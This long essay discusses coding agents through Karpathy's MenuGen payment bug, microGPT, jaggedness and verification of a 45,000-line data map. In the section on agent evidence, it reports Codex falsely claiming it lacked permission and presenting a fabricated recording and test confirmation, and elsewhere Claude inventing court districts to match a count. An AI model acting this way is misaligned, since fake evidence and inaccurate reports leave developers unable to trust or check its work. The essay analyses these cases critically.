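When Leo's payment arrives, MenuGen searches for an account with the email address leo@office.example and finds none. The payment went through, so Stripe reports no error, and Leo will probably be the first to notice that his credits are missing. If a colleague had a MenuGen account under the address Leo typed, the colleague would get Leo's credits.

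Mina could have trouble later too. *OpenID Connect*, Google's guide for developers who offer Google sign-in, warns that an account's email address can change and may not be unique to that account. It advises them to identify users by a separate ID, which Google never changes or reuses.

The fix is simple because Leo is already signed in when he clicks "buy", so MenuGen can identify him. It can give him a permanent number at his first visit, say 1842, and attach it to the purchase. After he pays, MenuGen reads the number from Stripe's record and adds the credits to user 1842, whatever address he typed. Stripe has a field for this purpose, but Karpathy's agent used another one, which holds any extra information an app attaches.

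MenuGen could also have filled in Leo's Google address on the payment page. He would then have received his credits, but they would still have depended on an address that can change.

### Why ordinary tests pass

A developer who tests the payment code by himself is in Mina's position. He signs in with his own email address, types it again at checkout and sees the credits appear. He learns nothing new by repeating the test.

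gu-log (2026) points out that automatic tests would probably miss the mistake too, because test emails are always the same. An agent might create a user called test@example.com, simulate a payment from test@example.com and check that the balance goes up. That test runs the line of code with the mistake in it, so a report that the tests had run every line would not rule out the mistake.

Testing the app on a few friends may not reveal the error. If one customer in ten uses a different email address at checkout than at sign-in, the chance that five friends all use matching addresses is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

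The agent might even write a test for Leo's case and get it wrong. It could decide that a payment from an unknown address should log a warning without causing a crash, and the faulty program would pass. A useful test would check that the credits go to whoever was signed in when the purchase began. An agent given that requirement could try hundreds of combinations of addresses, but anyone able to write the requirement would already have nearly found the mistake.

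A daily check takes less work and can catch errors that nobody has predicted. A program compares the payments Stripe received with the credits MenuGen gave out. Leo's $5 would appear without matching credits, and the developer could then look for the cause.

Karpathy needed none of this because he saw the problem himself, before he switched the payments from development to live use, as he explains in *Vibe coding MenuGen*. Dubach's statement that the code "worked until two emails diverged" misleadingly sounds as if a customer had lost money. Karpathy objected to the code, and Claude rewrote it with unique user IDs. Its reply also contained a promise to do it correctly in future, which Karpathy called "just gaslighting", presumably because the model would not retain it.

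### An example from before December

On stage in April 2026, Karpathy called this the kind of mistake that agents "still" make. But he had described it in his post of 27 April 2025. He had built MenuGen with Cursor and Claude 3.7, months before the release of the models that changed his mind about agents.

So the story isn't evidence that newer models make this mistake. A current agent might well get it right, since Google and Stripe both publish the answer, although Claude 3.7 was presumably trained on similar advice. An easy test would be to ask a current agent to build the same payment system twenty times and count the failures, but Karpathy did not mention trying this. His January list of errors is better evidence that agents "still" make such mistakes, because it dates from after the change and puts wrong assumptions first.

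The old post describes many failures, most of them impossible to miss. For example, the site did not work for an hour because Karpathy's access keys for OpenAI and the image generator were in a file that his tools had correctly not uploaded. He hated this problem, but unlike the email error, it had to be fixed before he could launch the app.

Karpathy needed little technical knowledge to find that error. He had almost no experience of web development, had written none of the code and admitted that he didn't really know how MenuGen worked. But he knew that people can have more than one email address, and he was watching when the agent failed to account for this.

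When Karpathy built MenuGen in 2025, he spent most of his time in the browser, copying keys and settings from one service to another, and he almost gave up while setting up the Google login. He now hopes to type "build MenuGen" and have an agent put the whole app online without his touching anything. That would remove most of the misery, but also the hours he spent paying attention to how the payments worked.

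Karpathy has also seen a version of MenuGen with no payment code. A user can give Gemini, Google's model, a photo of the menu and ask it to draw the dishes onto the photo. "That app shouldn't exist," Karpathy said of his own program. Gemini works well for somebody who already has it, but anyone who wants to sell such pictures still has to make sure that a customer like Leo receives the credits.

### What the person specifies and what the agent remembers

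Karpathy compared agents to interns. The person decides what to build, designs it and judges the result, and the agents fill in the rest. He wanted people to begin by working out a detailed specification with the agent, perhaps as the program's documentation. The agent could write most of it while the person took charge of the main points. He said he didn't even like plan mode, though it was useful, because he had something more general in mind. In January he had wanted a lighter version of plan mode, but now he wanted a more thorough one.

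A few lines of instructions might have been enough for MenuGen's payments: every user has a permanent ID, email addresses are only for contacting people, and each payment adds credits once, to the user who started it. The agent can look up what Stripe calls the relevant field, and the word "once" means it must allow for a payment notice that arrives twice.

But a specification covers only what someone thought to include. Karpathy caught the email error by watching the agent, and his post mentions no specification beyond a description of the app, although Dubach calls the error "the kind of mistake only a human spec catches". A second agent told to look for ways a customer could lose money might also have caught it. The reason to write the rule down is that Karpathy would not have had to be watching at the right moment.

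His other example comes from neural networks, his area of expertise. Programs store the numbers in grids called tensors, and the libraries that handle them differ in small ways. To add up a tensor's rows or columns, a programmer sets an argument called "dim" in PyTorch and "axis" in NumPy. Karpathy told Zhan that he no longer remembers which library uses which name, because he leaves that to the agents. But he still has to understand whether an operation copies the numbers or only creates a new view of them.

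A tensor of 30,000 by 30,000 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 3.6 GB. PyTorch can swap its rows and columns without moving anything, because the result is a view, which reads the same stored numbers in a different order. If the agent then asks for the swapped numbers to be contiguous, meaning stored in their new order, PyTorch makes a copy and the program needs 7.2 GB. The numbers are the same either way, so a test that checks only them will pass. The copy is sometimes worth making because later steps may run faster, but somebody has to weigh that against the extra memory.

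Views can also lead to wrong answers. PyTorch's *Tensor Views* explains that changing a number in a view also changes it in the original. "Reshape" sometimes returns a view and sometimes a copy, and PyTorch's documentation advises programmers not to rely on getting either one. Suppose an agent reshapes a tensor, sets part of the result to zero and expects the original to change. This works with a freshly made tensor, but if the tensor's rows and columns have been swapped, PyTorch may have to make a copy, leaving the original unchanged. Tests that use only freshly made tensors will miss the error for the same reason that the payment tests miss Leo.

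A wrong argument name, by contrast, usually stops the program with an error message, so forgetting the right one does little harm. This is a good argument for Karpathy's division of labour, at least for a library as widely used as PyTorch. Agents' memory is less reliable for services that change often. While building MenuGen, Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of code for an outdated version of Clerk, the login service, and Karpathy had to keep pasting in the current documentation. Agents can now look up documentation themselves, as the one that built his camera dashboard did.

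He ended the talk by quoting a tweet he kept thinking about: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." He felt he was becoming the bottleneck, because he had to know what he was building and why before he could direct anyone.

### Vibe coding and agentic engineering

Zhan asked how vibe coding differs from "agentic engineering", Karpathy's newer term. Karpathy said vibe coding "raises the floor" because anybody can now make software. Agentic engineering means using agents to work faster while keeping the standards of professional software. He said programmers are still responsible for their software, "just as before", and can't excuse security holes by saying an agent wrote the code.

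The summary on his blog adds a sensible list of what an agentic engineer does, such as inspecting diffs and managing permissions. The model compiled this list from his posts and the transcript, and he did not give it on stage. He said that people who are very good at agentic engineering gain far more than a factor of ten, but offered no measurement.

MenuGen doesn't fit neatly into either category. Karpathy called it vibe coding and said agents wrote all of it. But he was selling credits to strangers at a 10% markup, and he would have owed Leo his credits no matter how casually he had made the app. In 2025 he concluded that vibe coding a whole web app was "not a good idea for anything of actual importance".

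He was also paying more attention than the label suggests. A month before the MenuGen post, he wrote in reply to an article by Willison that he rarely went "full out vibe coding" and more often still looked at the code. The two terms fit parts of a program better than a whole program or a person. Karpathy could safely vibe code MenuGen's colourful fonts, because he would see any mistake on the screen, but he needed to treat the payments as engineering.

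### "A heart attack" from code he had not corrected

Karpathy said in the talk that around December the agents' code "just came out fine", that he kept asking for more, and that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected it. These remarks seem to contradict his complaint, in the same talk, that agents' code sometimes gives him a heart attack.

Code can do what Karpathy asked and still be ugly. As he put it, "it works, but it's just really gross." He had a folder full of side projects, and he can leave the code ugly in any that nobody else will read.

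After saying that he trusted the system more and more, Karpathy added, "and then I was vibe coding." His blog's transcript omits those words, but they also help explain his account. Someone vibe coding doesn't read the code closely, so he finds less to correct. If Karpathy had built MenuGen that way, he would have paid with his own email address, received his credits and corrected nothing. The error would have stayed in the app, and he could truthfully have said that the code came out fine.

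Taken literally, the first remark still doesn't fit his January note, which mentions corrections. The remark probably describes a successful stretch of side projects during his winter break. It is decent evidence that the programs did what he wanted when he ran them, but little evidence about errors he could have found only by reading the code.

Karpathy suspected that the models still write ugly code because the labs' training has no reward for elegant code, or not a good enough one. As another example, he mentioned microGPT, a tiny training program that the models could not simplify further. The email error should be easier to fix through training, since a program can check whether Leo got his credits.

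### A hiring test with attackers

Karpathy said most companies still hire programmers by giving them puzzles. He would rather watch a candidate use agents to build something big, such as a copy of Twitter for agents, and make it good and secure. Other agents would then simulate activity on the site, and he would set ten Codex agents to attack it, which should fail to break it. He offered this tentatively and did not say whether anyone had tried it.

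Attacking a candidate's site can settle some questions that reading the code cannot. If one of the ten agents gets into another user's account, the site has a security flaw, however tidy the code looks. If all ten fail, that is weaker evidence that the site is secure, because ten copies of one model may look in the same places, and they might find a flaw in a week that they missed in an hour.

The attackers could also miss an error like MenuGen's, because they would look for free credits or other people's data and would gain nothing from a payment that disappears. The simulated customers are more likely to find it if some of them pay with a second email address and someone checks whether their credits arrive. If the candidate's own agents invent the customers, they may give each of them only one address, so the company would do better to write its own customers and keep them secret until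 the end. It should also watch the candidate add a feature, because a site full of copied code can keep out ten attackers and still be very hard to change.

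## microGPT: a simplification the agents could not make

In February 2026 Karpathy published microGPT, a 200-line Python file that trains a very small language model and then generates text with it. He had spent about ten years writing shorter and shorter programs of this kind. microGPT is his main example of a job that agents could not do for him, although he thought they understood the finished file well enough to teach it.

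The file uses no outside libraries, so a reader can see every calculation. Programs that train large models contain far more code, but Karpathy calls the extra code "just efficiency" in *microgpt*, his guide to the file.

### What the 200 lines contain

The training data is a list of about 32,000 first names. The program gives each letter a number and adds one marker for both the start and end of a name, which makes 27 tokens. The model predicts the next token from the ones before it.

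The model is about 50 lines long and has 4,192 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It looks up a short list of numbers for each letter and its position, uses attention to bring in information from earlier letters, and passes the result through a small neural network. It then outputs a probability for each of the 27 tokens. Before training, these probabilities are nearly equal, so the loss is about ln 27, or 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is around 2.37, so the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 9% instead of 4%. It can then generate names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

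To train the model, the program has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Its automatic differentiation engine, or autograd, does this. Whenever the program adds or multiplies two numbers, the engine records the two numbers and how strongly each one affects the result. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying these effects.

Karpathy's guide gives the example *L* = *ab* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. If *a* rises by 0.001, the product *ab* rises by 0.003 and the second term by 0.001, so *L* rises by 0.004 and the gradient for *a* is 4. The engine computes the same gradient by adding the contributions of the two routes from *a* to *L*, which are 3 through the product and 1 through the second term. Adam, the optimizer, then uses running averages of the gradients to set how far each parameter moves.

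Karpathy told No Priors that the model takes 50 lines, autograd 100 and Adam 10. The figures for the model and Adam fit the published file, but its autograd engine has only 43 lines. He may have been remembering an older version. On 11 February he posted a 243-line file with the comment "I cannot simplify this any further", which gu-log's *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction* (2026) quotes. He then found a simpler autograd engine and cut the file to 200 lines, writing "Surely this is it now!" in a post quoted in *The Illustrated MicroGPT*. If all 43 lines he removed came from the engine, it previously had about 86.

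The file could be six lines shorter if it replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter directly against its gradient. The guide mentions this method, but Karpathy kept Adam because it is "smarter". When he told Guo that the program can't get any simpler, he meant without losing something he wants to teach.

### What he asked the agents to do

Karpathy told Guo that he had asked an agent to reduce neural network training to its simplest form, and it couldn't. At the Sequoia talk in April, he described prompting a model to keep simplifying, without success. "The models hate this," he said, and compared it to pulling teeth.

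Karpathy didn't name the model or describe what it produced, so it is unclear whether he got 300 readable lines or 2,000 bad ones. The request was also vague. Without clarification, an agent can't determine that the Adam optimizer has to stay but speed doesn't matter. Karpathy presumably cleared up some of this over repeated attempts, so vagueness probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

Karpathy called the 200 lines his "value add" and said that the agent gets everything else. *microgpt.py* (2026), an annotated edition of the file, gives an idea of what he meant. It sets prose explanations, produced with Claude Opus 4.6, beside the code. Explaining the file is much easier than writing it, because Karpathy had already decided what to leave out.

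### His explanation of jaggedness

Karpathy told Guo that using an agent felt like talking to both a brilliant PhD student who had been a systems programmer all their life and a 10-year-old. He calls this unevenness "jaggedness". Guo pointed out that a person can also be very good at maths and tell terrible jokes. Karpathy agreed, but he thinks people's abilities are much more closely linked than an agent's.

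His explanation begins with reinforcement learning. In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, he wrote that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. Code with tests meets all three conditions, as does AutoResearch with its single score. Jokes have no such test, and Karpathy said that models still produce the same one as three or four years ago, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. He thinks that, for the same reason, models also lag in simplicity, taste and knowing when to ask a question.

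By April he had added a second cause, which is what laboratories choose to train. He believes that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because somebody at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. Laboratories also work harder on coding because businesses pay for it. The summary he published with the talk turns this into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

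This is a heuristic. Nobody has measured the four factors, and they overlap, since laboratories pay attention to coding partly because it is valuable. Karpathy also thought agents explained microGPT well, even though explanations are hard to score automatically. Multiplying the factors implies that a model can't be especially good at something very hard to check, but agents probably learned to explain from the enormous number of explanations in their training data.

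### What the car-wash question tests

Karpathy's other example is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user called Kevin, who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

A program could easily grade this question, because "drive" is right and "walk" is wrong, so it doesn't support the idea that models fail where nobody can check the answer. It fits the other half of Karpathy's explanation better, since laboratories had little reason to train models on questions about going to the car wash. He noted that models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", until somebody patched the problem.

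*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance to the car wash. The models' preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, whereas a model that understood the problem would recommend driving at any distance. Needing the car somewhat reduced the preference for walking but didn't rule it out. Six of the seven models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly across this and two similar scenarios. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the stated distance outweighs the unstated need for a car.

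The models have learned that a car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes such errors to a failure to use that knowledge when a familiar pattern suggests another answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right 100 times out of 100 with a short structured prompt. When the same structure was placed inside two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Karpathy might call this a skill issue, but a person who knows that the question needs a special prompt has probably already spotted the trap.

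These findings are compatible with his account, because they describe what goes wrong when the model answers, while he explains why training hadn't removed the problem. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) challenges him more directly. The researchers trained a network on an artificial task in which later results depended partly on sums from an earlier step. Learning to predict the results gave the network only a patchy ability to calculate the sums, and this explained some of its mistakes. The network had trained on exactly this task, so a laboratory's neglect can't be the only source of jaggedness. But a toy task may reveal little about a model that writes software.

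The weak spots are hard for users to predict. Gans argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that this can make a model hard to use productively even when it is very good on average. If an agent fails on 5% of jobs, a programmer who knows which kind can do those himself, but one who doesn't know has to check every job.

### Can a program score simplicity?

Karpathy sees no fundamental obstacle to adding the missing reward for elegant code, and said that laboratories "just haven't done it yet".

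Some evidence fits the idea that such a reward is missing. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compares models' successful bug fixes with the ones people wrote. For every model, more than 15% of the fixes were over one and a half times as long as the human version, and newer models tended to do worse. But newer models also solve harder problems, so the models aren't all compared on the same fixes. In *SWE-CI* (2026), by contrast, models changed fewer lines than people did, but their code was more complex.

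Training may also encourage long answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, describes research in which reward models scored longer responses higher, and a common training method that makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. If this carries over to code, which nobody has shown directly, rewarding elegance wouldn't be enough, and laboratories would also have to stop accidentally rewarding length.

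Researchers already have several ways to score complexity. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) uses 137 rules to find wasteful code and gives each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of independent paths through a function. A function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20 has a weight of 20 × 10, or 200. If a programmer splits it into four functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 5 each, each has a weight of 25, for a total of 100.

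Such measurements can help without new training. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a program measured the functions an agent had just changed and added the results to the agent's context. The agents reworked most of the reported functions, and their code became structurally simpler and no less correct. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses the score from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, as a training reward.

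But code can get a low complexity score without having the simplicity Karpathy wanted. An agent rewarded only for simple code could return an empty file. If it also had to match microGPT's loss in as few lines as possible, it could put five statements on each line, making the file shorter but harder to read. Counting operations instead of lines would prevent this, but the agent might still remove the Adam optimizer.

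*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) suggests a better test, which is to see how hard it is to build a second change on the first. The second change was harder when agents had written the first, and the usual complexity measures generally didn't explain why. A laboratory could reward code that makes the next change easier, but each score would require a second programming job. The equivalent for microGPT would be to find out how much people learn from the file, which would take even longer.

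People also disagree about what is simple. *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT* describes a programmer with no knowledge of machine learning who disliked scrolling up and down the single file. He split it into several classes and files, and the model then felt less "magical". Karpathy was pleased that his file fits neatly into three columns.

### Whether newer models can do it

Karpathy made his attempts before 20 March 2026, and he still described the problem in the present tense in April. AI labs have released much stronger models since then, but nobody appears to have repeated the task with one of them and published the result. Karpathy's June post about Claude Fable 5, which Willison quotes, praises it for visualisations, tests and faster code, but doesn't mention simplification. His failed attempts are therefore evidence about the models of early 2026, and it is not known whether current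 ones would also fail.

Giving a new model the original request would no longer show whether it can make the simplification itself, because microGPT has been public since February and the model may have memorized it in training. A fairer test would use a program that has no famous short version, such as a small image generator. The tester would have to say in advance what the simplified program must keep, and readers could compare the model's version with an expert's without knowing who wrote which.

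### Writing for agents that teach people

microGPT also changed how Karpathy thinks about teaching. A year earlier he would have made a video about it, he told Guo, but now anyone can ask an agent to explain the code. "I'm explaining it to agents," he said. An agent can then adapt the explanation to each person and repeat it with endless patience. He suggested writing a "skill", a set of instructions that gives the agent an order in which to teach the parts. He also wanted software documentation to be in plain text files for agents instead of web pages for people.

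In practice, he did not go this far. His guide to microGPT is long, and he wrote it for "an interested reader", with worked examples and answers to common questions. A second transcript of the interview, in Paradžik's *Andrej Karpathy on the future of education* (2026), also includes his remark that he could probably still explain things "a little bit better than the agents", though he expected to lose that advantage soon.

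The programmer who split up the file also used AI to merge Karpathy's guide into the code as comments, which saved him from switching between the code and the browser. The commented code was more than 600 lines long. The agent adapted the lesson to one learner, but it had a person's careful explanation to work from.

Karpathy said in April that people can outsource their thinking but not their understanding. An agent can therefore prepare a lesson, but the learner still has to understand it. He was less consistent about whether the agents understand anything. He told Guo that the agent "totally" understood why he had written microGPT as he did, but a month later he told Zhan that models "do not fully excel at understanding". In October he had said that if he can't build something, he doesn't understand it. By that standard, an agent that can explain microGPT but can't write it doesn't understand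 it either.

The same rule applies to someone who has only listened to the agent. Karpathy's guide recommends building the program in six versions, starting with a table that counts pairs of letters and adding Adam last. A learner can ask an agent for help at each stage and test its answers by changing the code. For example, if the agent says the engine must add up the effects of both routes from *a* to *L*, the learner can make the engine overwrite the old value and see that the gradient for *a* comes out as 3 instead of 4.

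## A 45,000-line data map: checking code too long to read

On 26 November 2026 Karpathy published an interactive map of the United States in the style of Civilization, a strategy game whose world is made of tiles. The program is about 225 times as long as microGPT. IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, made by his employer Anthropic, built it from 31 public data sources in seven hours. Karpathy noted that Claude had skipped some states and territories.

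The sources use different file formats and divide the country up in different ways, and the program has to fit all of them onto one grid of 25 km hexagons. O’Shei (2026), in *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift*, estimates that connecting so many sources would normally take weeks. (ETL stands for extract, transform and load, the work of collecting data, converting it and storing it.)

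A place can disappear from such a map without an error message. If the hexagons measure 25 km between opposite sides, each covers about 540 km², and Washington, D.C., would fill less than a third of one. A program that gives each hexagon to the state covering most of it would leave Washington out, even if it had downloaded the city's data correctly. Connecticut could disappear for a different reason. In 2022 the Census Bureau replaced its eight counties with nine planning regions, which have new codes. If a program combines an older table with a newer map and keeps only the rows whose codes match, it drops the whole state. Karpathy's map may have lost its states in some other way.

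### More than 100 lines a minute

Claude wrote the 45,000 lines in seven hours, or about 6,400 an hour, so Karpathy could not have read every line as Claude wrote it. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* explains that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Karpathy could have read the map's code afterwards, but at 400 lines an hour, an assumed speed for careful reading, that would have taken 112 hours, or nearly three working weeks. In February he had liked NanoClaw, which at 4,000 lines is about an eleventh as long as the map, partly because he could keep its code in his head.

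Even reading the code might not have revealed the missing state. An instruction to keep only matching rows is common and often correct, so a reviewer would notice the problem only if they knew about Connecticut's new codes. Anyone who knows the shape of the country can see the gap on the finished map. Wrong numbers are harder to spot, and O'Shei points out that it's still difficult to check whether every county's figures match the government source.

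### Three checks on the results

Looking up every figure by hand would take far too long, but a few quick checks can find many errors. These three are examples, and Karpathy may have done something else. The first is to compare the map's state and territory names with the official list. The second is to add up the populations of all the counties and compare the sum with the published national total. The third is to look up 30 random figures from the map in their original sources.

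| Error on the map | Do the names reveal it? | Does the total reveal it? | Do 30 random figures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming is missing | yes | yes | no |
| Guam is missing | yes | no | no |
| Two counties called Polk have each other's population | no | no | probably not |
| Every county has its population from 2010 instead of 2020 | no | yes | probably |
| The map shows mean income as median income | no | no | probably |

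The official list has 56 names: the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and the five inhabited territories. A check should compare the names themselves, because a wrong list can also have 56 entries. Midwest Frontier AI's *Yes, Claude Code is Amazing. It Also Still Hallucinates* (2026) describes a map of federal court districts that Claude Opus 4.5 drew. In a later session, Claude counted 91 districts where there should have been 94. The map lacked three island territories, but instead of adding them, Claude began to split South Carolina's only district into an Eastern and a Western District, neither of which exists.

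Two more splits like that would have brought the count to 94. Comparing the names would have revealed the three missing islands and the two invented districts. It is also safer than relying on a person's memory. For example, the post lists the Marshall Islands among the missing territories, but they are an independent country, and the court district is in the Northern Mariana Islands.

The second check compares the map's total with the 2020 census count of 331,449,281 people in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Without Wyoming, the map's total would be 576,851 too low. That is 0.17%, so a programmer who dismisses any difference under 1% as rounding would miss a whole state. Leaving out Guam makes no difference, because the national total doesn't include the territories.

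The total also stays the same if the program swaps two counties' populations. If it confuses Polk County, Iowa, which had 492,401 people, with Polk County, Florida, which had 725,046, the two errors cancel out. An early version of Midwest Frontier AI's map showed counties in the wrong places, probably because Claude had matched them by name and ignored the state. Comparing the totals state by state would reveal the Polk County swap, because Iowa would have 232,645 people too many, but it wouldn't reveal a swap between two counties in the same state.

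Some figures can't simply be added up. To combine unemployment rates, for example, the check has to weight each rate by the number of workers. If a county with 900,000 workers has 4% unemployment and another with 100,000 has 10%, the average of the two rates is 7%, but 46,000 of the million workers are unemployed, so the combined rate is 4.6%. Even weighting doesn't work for median incomes, because county medians alone don't determine the national median.

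Looking up individual figures works for rates and medians too, and it can reveal a wrong year, column or unit. But a random sample of 30 figures can miss errors. If one figure in a hundred is wrong, the chance that the sample includes a wrong one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If the program has misread every figure in one of 31 equally large sources, the chance is 1 − (30/31)³⁰, or 63%.

Checking three figures from every source would be better. At two minutes each, the 93 lookups would take about three hours, and they would be sure to include the source that the program misread. The programmer should choose the places from the official list, because a sample taken from the map can't include a state that the map is missing.

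Someone who knows the subject can add awkward cases. Virginia has cities that belong to no county, and Claude's first attempt at the court map got them wrong even though its plan had mentioned the problem. The federal district of Wyoming also includes the parts of Yellowstone National Park that lie in Idaho and Montana. When Midwest Frontier AI asked Claude to correct the borders around the park, Claude removed the park from every district and left a blank space. All the district names were still on the map, so checking them against a list would not have revealed the gap, but the districts' total area would have been too small.

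An agent can write these checks quickly, but the official figures have to come from outside the program. If the agent takes its list of states from a table that is already missing Connecticut, the check will pass.

### Luu's case for testing

Dan Luu, a programmer who used to work at the chip maker Centaur, thinks randomly generated tests can do more for reliability than reading code. He writes in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* that Centaur, which relied on such tests, shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Its engineers ran about ten minutes of tests before saving a change. After that, most of the company's test machines generated and ran new tests, while the rest repeated old ones, which took three months to run in full. Engineers asked a colleague to review their code only when they thought something was particularly tricky.

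People often tell Luu that skipping review is too risky for a product with millions of users. He replies that their companies already rely on review and ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur did. If he is right, review protects their products much less than they think.

The thousandfold figure is a rough guess. Besides its large testing staff, Centaur had an advantage that most companies lack: a processor's manual defines the correct result of each instruction, so a program can check millions of random cases. But Luu's argument fits the map quite well, because published totals can take the place of the manual and nobody was going to read all the code. Luu notes that one person using agents can easily generate more code than ten people can review.

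Willison similarly wrote in August that the key skill in using coding agents is instructing them and verifying their changes with confidence. This sometimes means reviewing every line, but he doesn't think that was ever the most effective way to validate a change.

McCarthy's team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, goes further by following the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, 2026). People provide specifications and scenarios, and agents keep writing and testing code against them. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) connects this with the "Dark Factory", Dan Shapiro's name for a level of AI use at which nobody looks at the code.

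### When the agent's evidence is false

Luu also has good reason to distrust the evidence agents provide. The fake video he received from Codex came at the end of a long exchange in mid-2025. He had asked Codex which change within a range of dates had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named changes that couldn't be responsible, including one made after that range. Then it named a plausible one and reported that a test had confirmed it.

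Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it didn't have permission and offered a recording made with Playwright, a program that controls a web browser. The recording showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards.

Reading the suspected change might not have exposed the fake, since the change looked plausible. Luu had to run the real program himself, a test that Codex had not set up. Similarly, if Claude reports that all the map's totals match, the programmer can download the official table himself and compare a few of them.

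Even real tests written by agents can be useless. In a later experiment, Luu asked agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the compression format Zstd from its specification. He compared 26 sets of instructions about testing, with 80 runs of each at two effort settings, and scored the programs with tests that the agents couldn't see. Agents with no instructions about testing did better than average, mostly because the others used the testing techniques badly.

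One part of Zstd requires reversing the order of some bits, and agents often forgot to do this. Their own tests missed the mistake when the data read the same in both directions, like 1-0-1. Data like 1-1-0 would have exposed it. Similarly, an agent could test the map's county matching only on counties with unique names and never discover the problem with Polk.

When Luu told agents to use Rust's standard test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort, but their programs were no more correct. When he told them to compare different versions of the program, none wrote two complete versions, and some put the same bug into both versions of a part. Tests with random data mostly tried invalid input that the program rejected immediately. Only 10 of 160 runs generated sensibly structured random data, and half of those found real bugs.

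Newer models do better. Luu, in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that over 99% of the Zstd programs passed all the hidden tests at medium effort, compared with about 63% for the earlier model. The agents also used the testing techniques more sensibly. But no set of instructions produced a fully correct version of the document converter Pandoc, a much harder job, even after about 14 rounds on average. Pandoc handles many file formats, as the map does, so the Pandoc result is probably the better guide to how far to trust an agent to test a program like Karpathy's.

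### The case for reading

Experienced programmers often find fault with code that passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would reject about half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three established Python projects reviewed 296 contributions.

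The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a person, could not revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Maintainers can also reject correct code because it is hard to maintain or doesn't suit the project, so the figure doesn't mean half of the fixes were wrong. It does show that people who know a project well look for things its tests leave out.

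In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis explains that programmers who rely on tests can also lose their understanding of the code. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work, but an agent's change can pass every test while the reviewer understands none of it. Spinellis concludes that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. This is a serious problem for the map, because nobody could understand 45,000 lines in the day it took to build them.

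Adventures in Nodeland, a programming newsletter, accepts that reviewing is now slower than writing code and argues that people should "get much better at the review part". Its suggestions include learning how agents commonly fail and finding more efficient ways to verify what the code does. Checking the map's totals would be one such way, so this defence of review is closer to Willison's position than to a demand that people read every line.

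### How much depends on the result

*The Z/L Continuum* (Volkov, 2026) proposes asking which changes a person needs to inspect and which need stronger systems of proof. For example, a Three Dots Labs author often doesn't review the presentation layer, the code that controls what users see, but holds complex production software to a stricter standard.

A missing state does little harm in Karpathy's map, because he told people about the problem and anyone looking for the state would see that it wasn't there. But suppose a government office used the same county table to decide who gets help with heating bills, and its program rejected any application from a county not in the table. If Connecticut were missing, the program would turn away every applicant there, and each letter would look like an ordinary rejection. A flood warning system with the same gap would send no warnings to Connecticut,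 and people there would assume they were safe.

The list of names would reveal this error in seconds, so the office should run that check, but it should also read some of the code. The rule that rejects unknown counties might be a single line, and tests that use only known counties would never run it. A reviewer who saw it would ask why those applications don't go to a caseworker. If 400 of the 45,000 lines decide who gets the money, a person can read them carefully in about an hour and rely on tests for the code that draws the hexagons. This works only if the agent keeps those lines together, so the office should ask for that at the start.

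The technical publisher O'Reilly cites two outages that Amazon had within three days in March 2026. Each lasted about six hours, and together they cost Amazon millions in lost orders. Public reports pointed to AI-assisted code that had gone out without the usual checkpoints. O'Reilly thinks a human reviewer might well have caught the problem, but that is a guess made in hindsight, and a better test or a more gradual release might have caught it too.

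Even excellent tests don't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the replica in which the tests ran, but the law assumes that somebody looked at the work. An office whose program rejected every applicant from Connecticut would need someone who had read the rule to explain the rejections to the applicants, and perhaps to a court.

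## Trials and surveys of other programmers: speed, review and loss of skill

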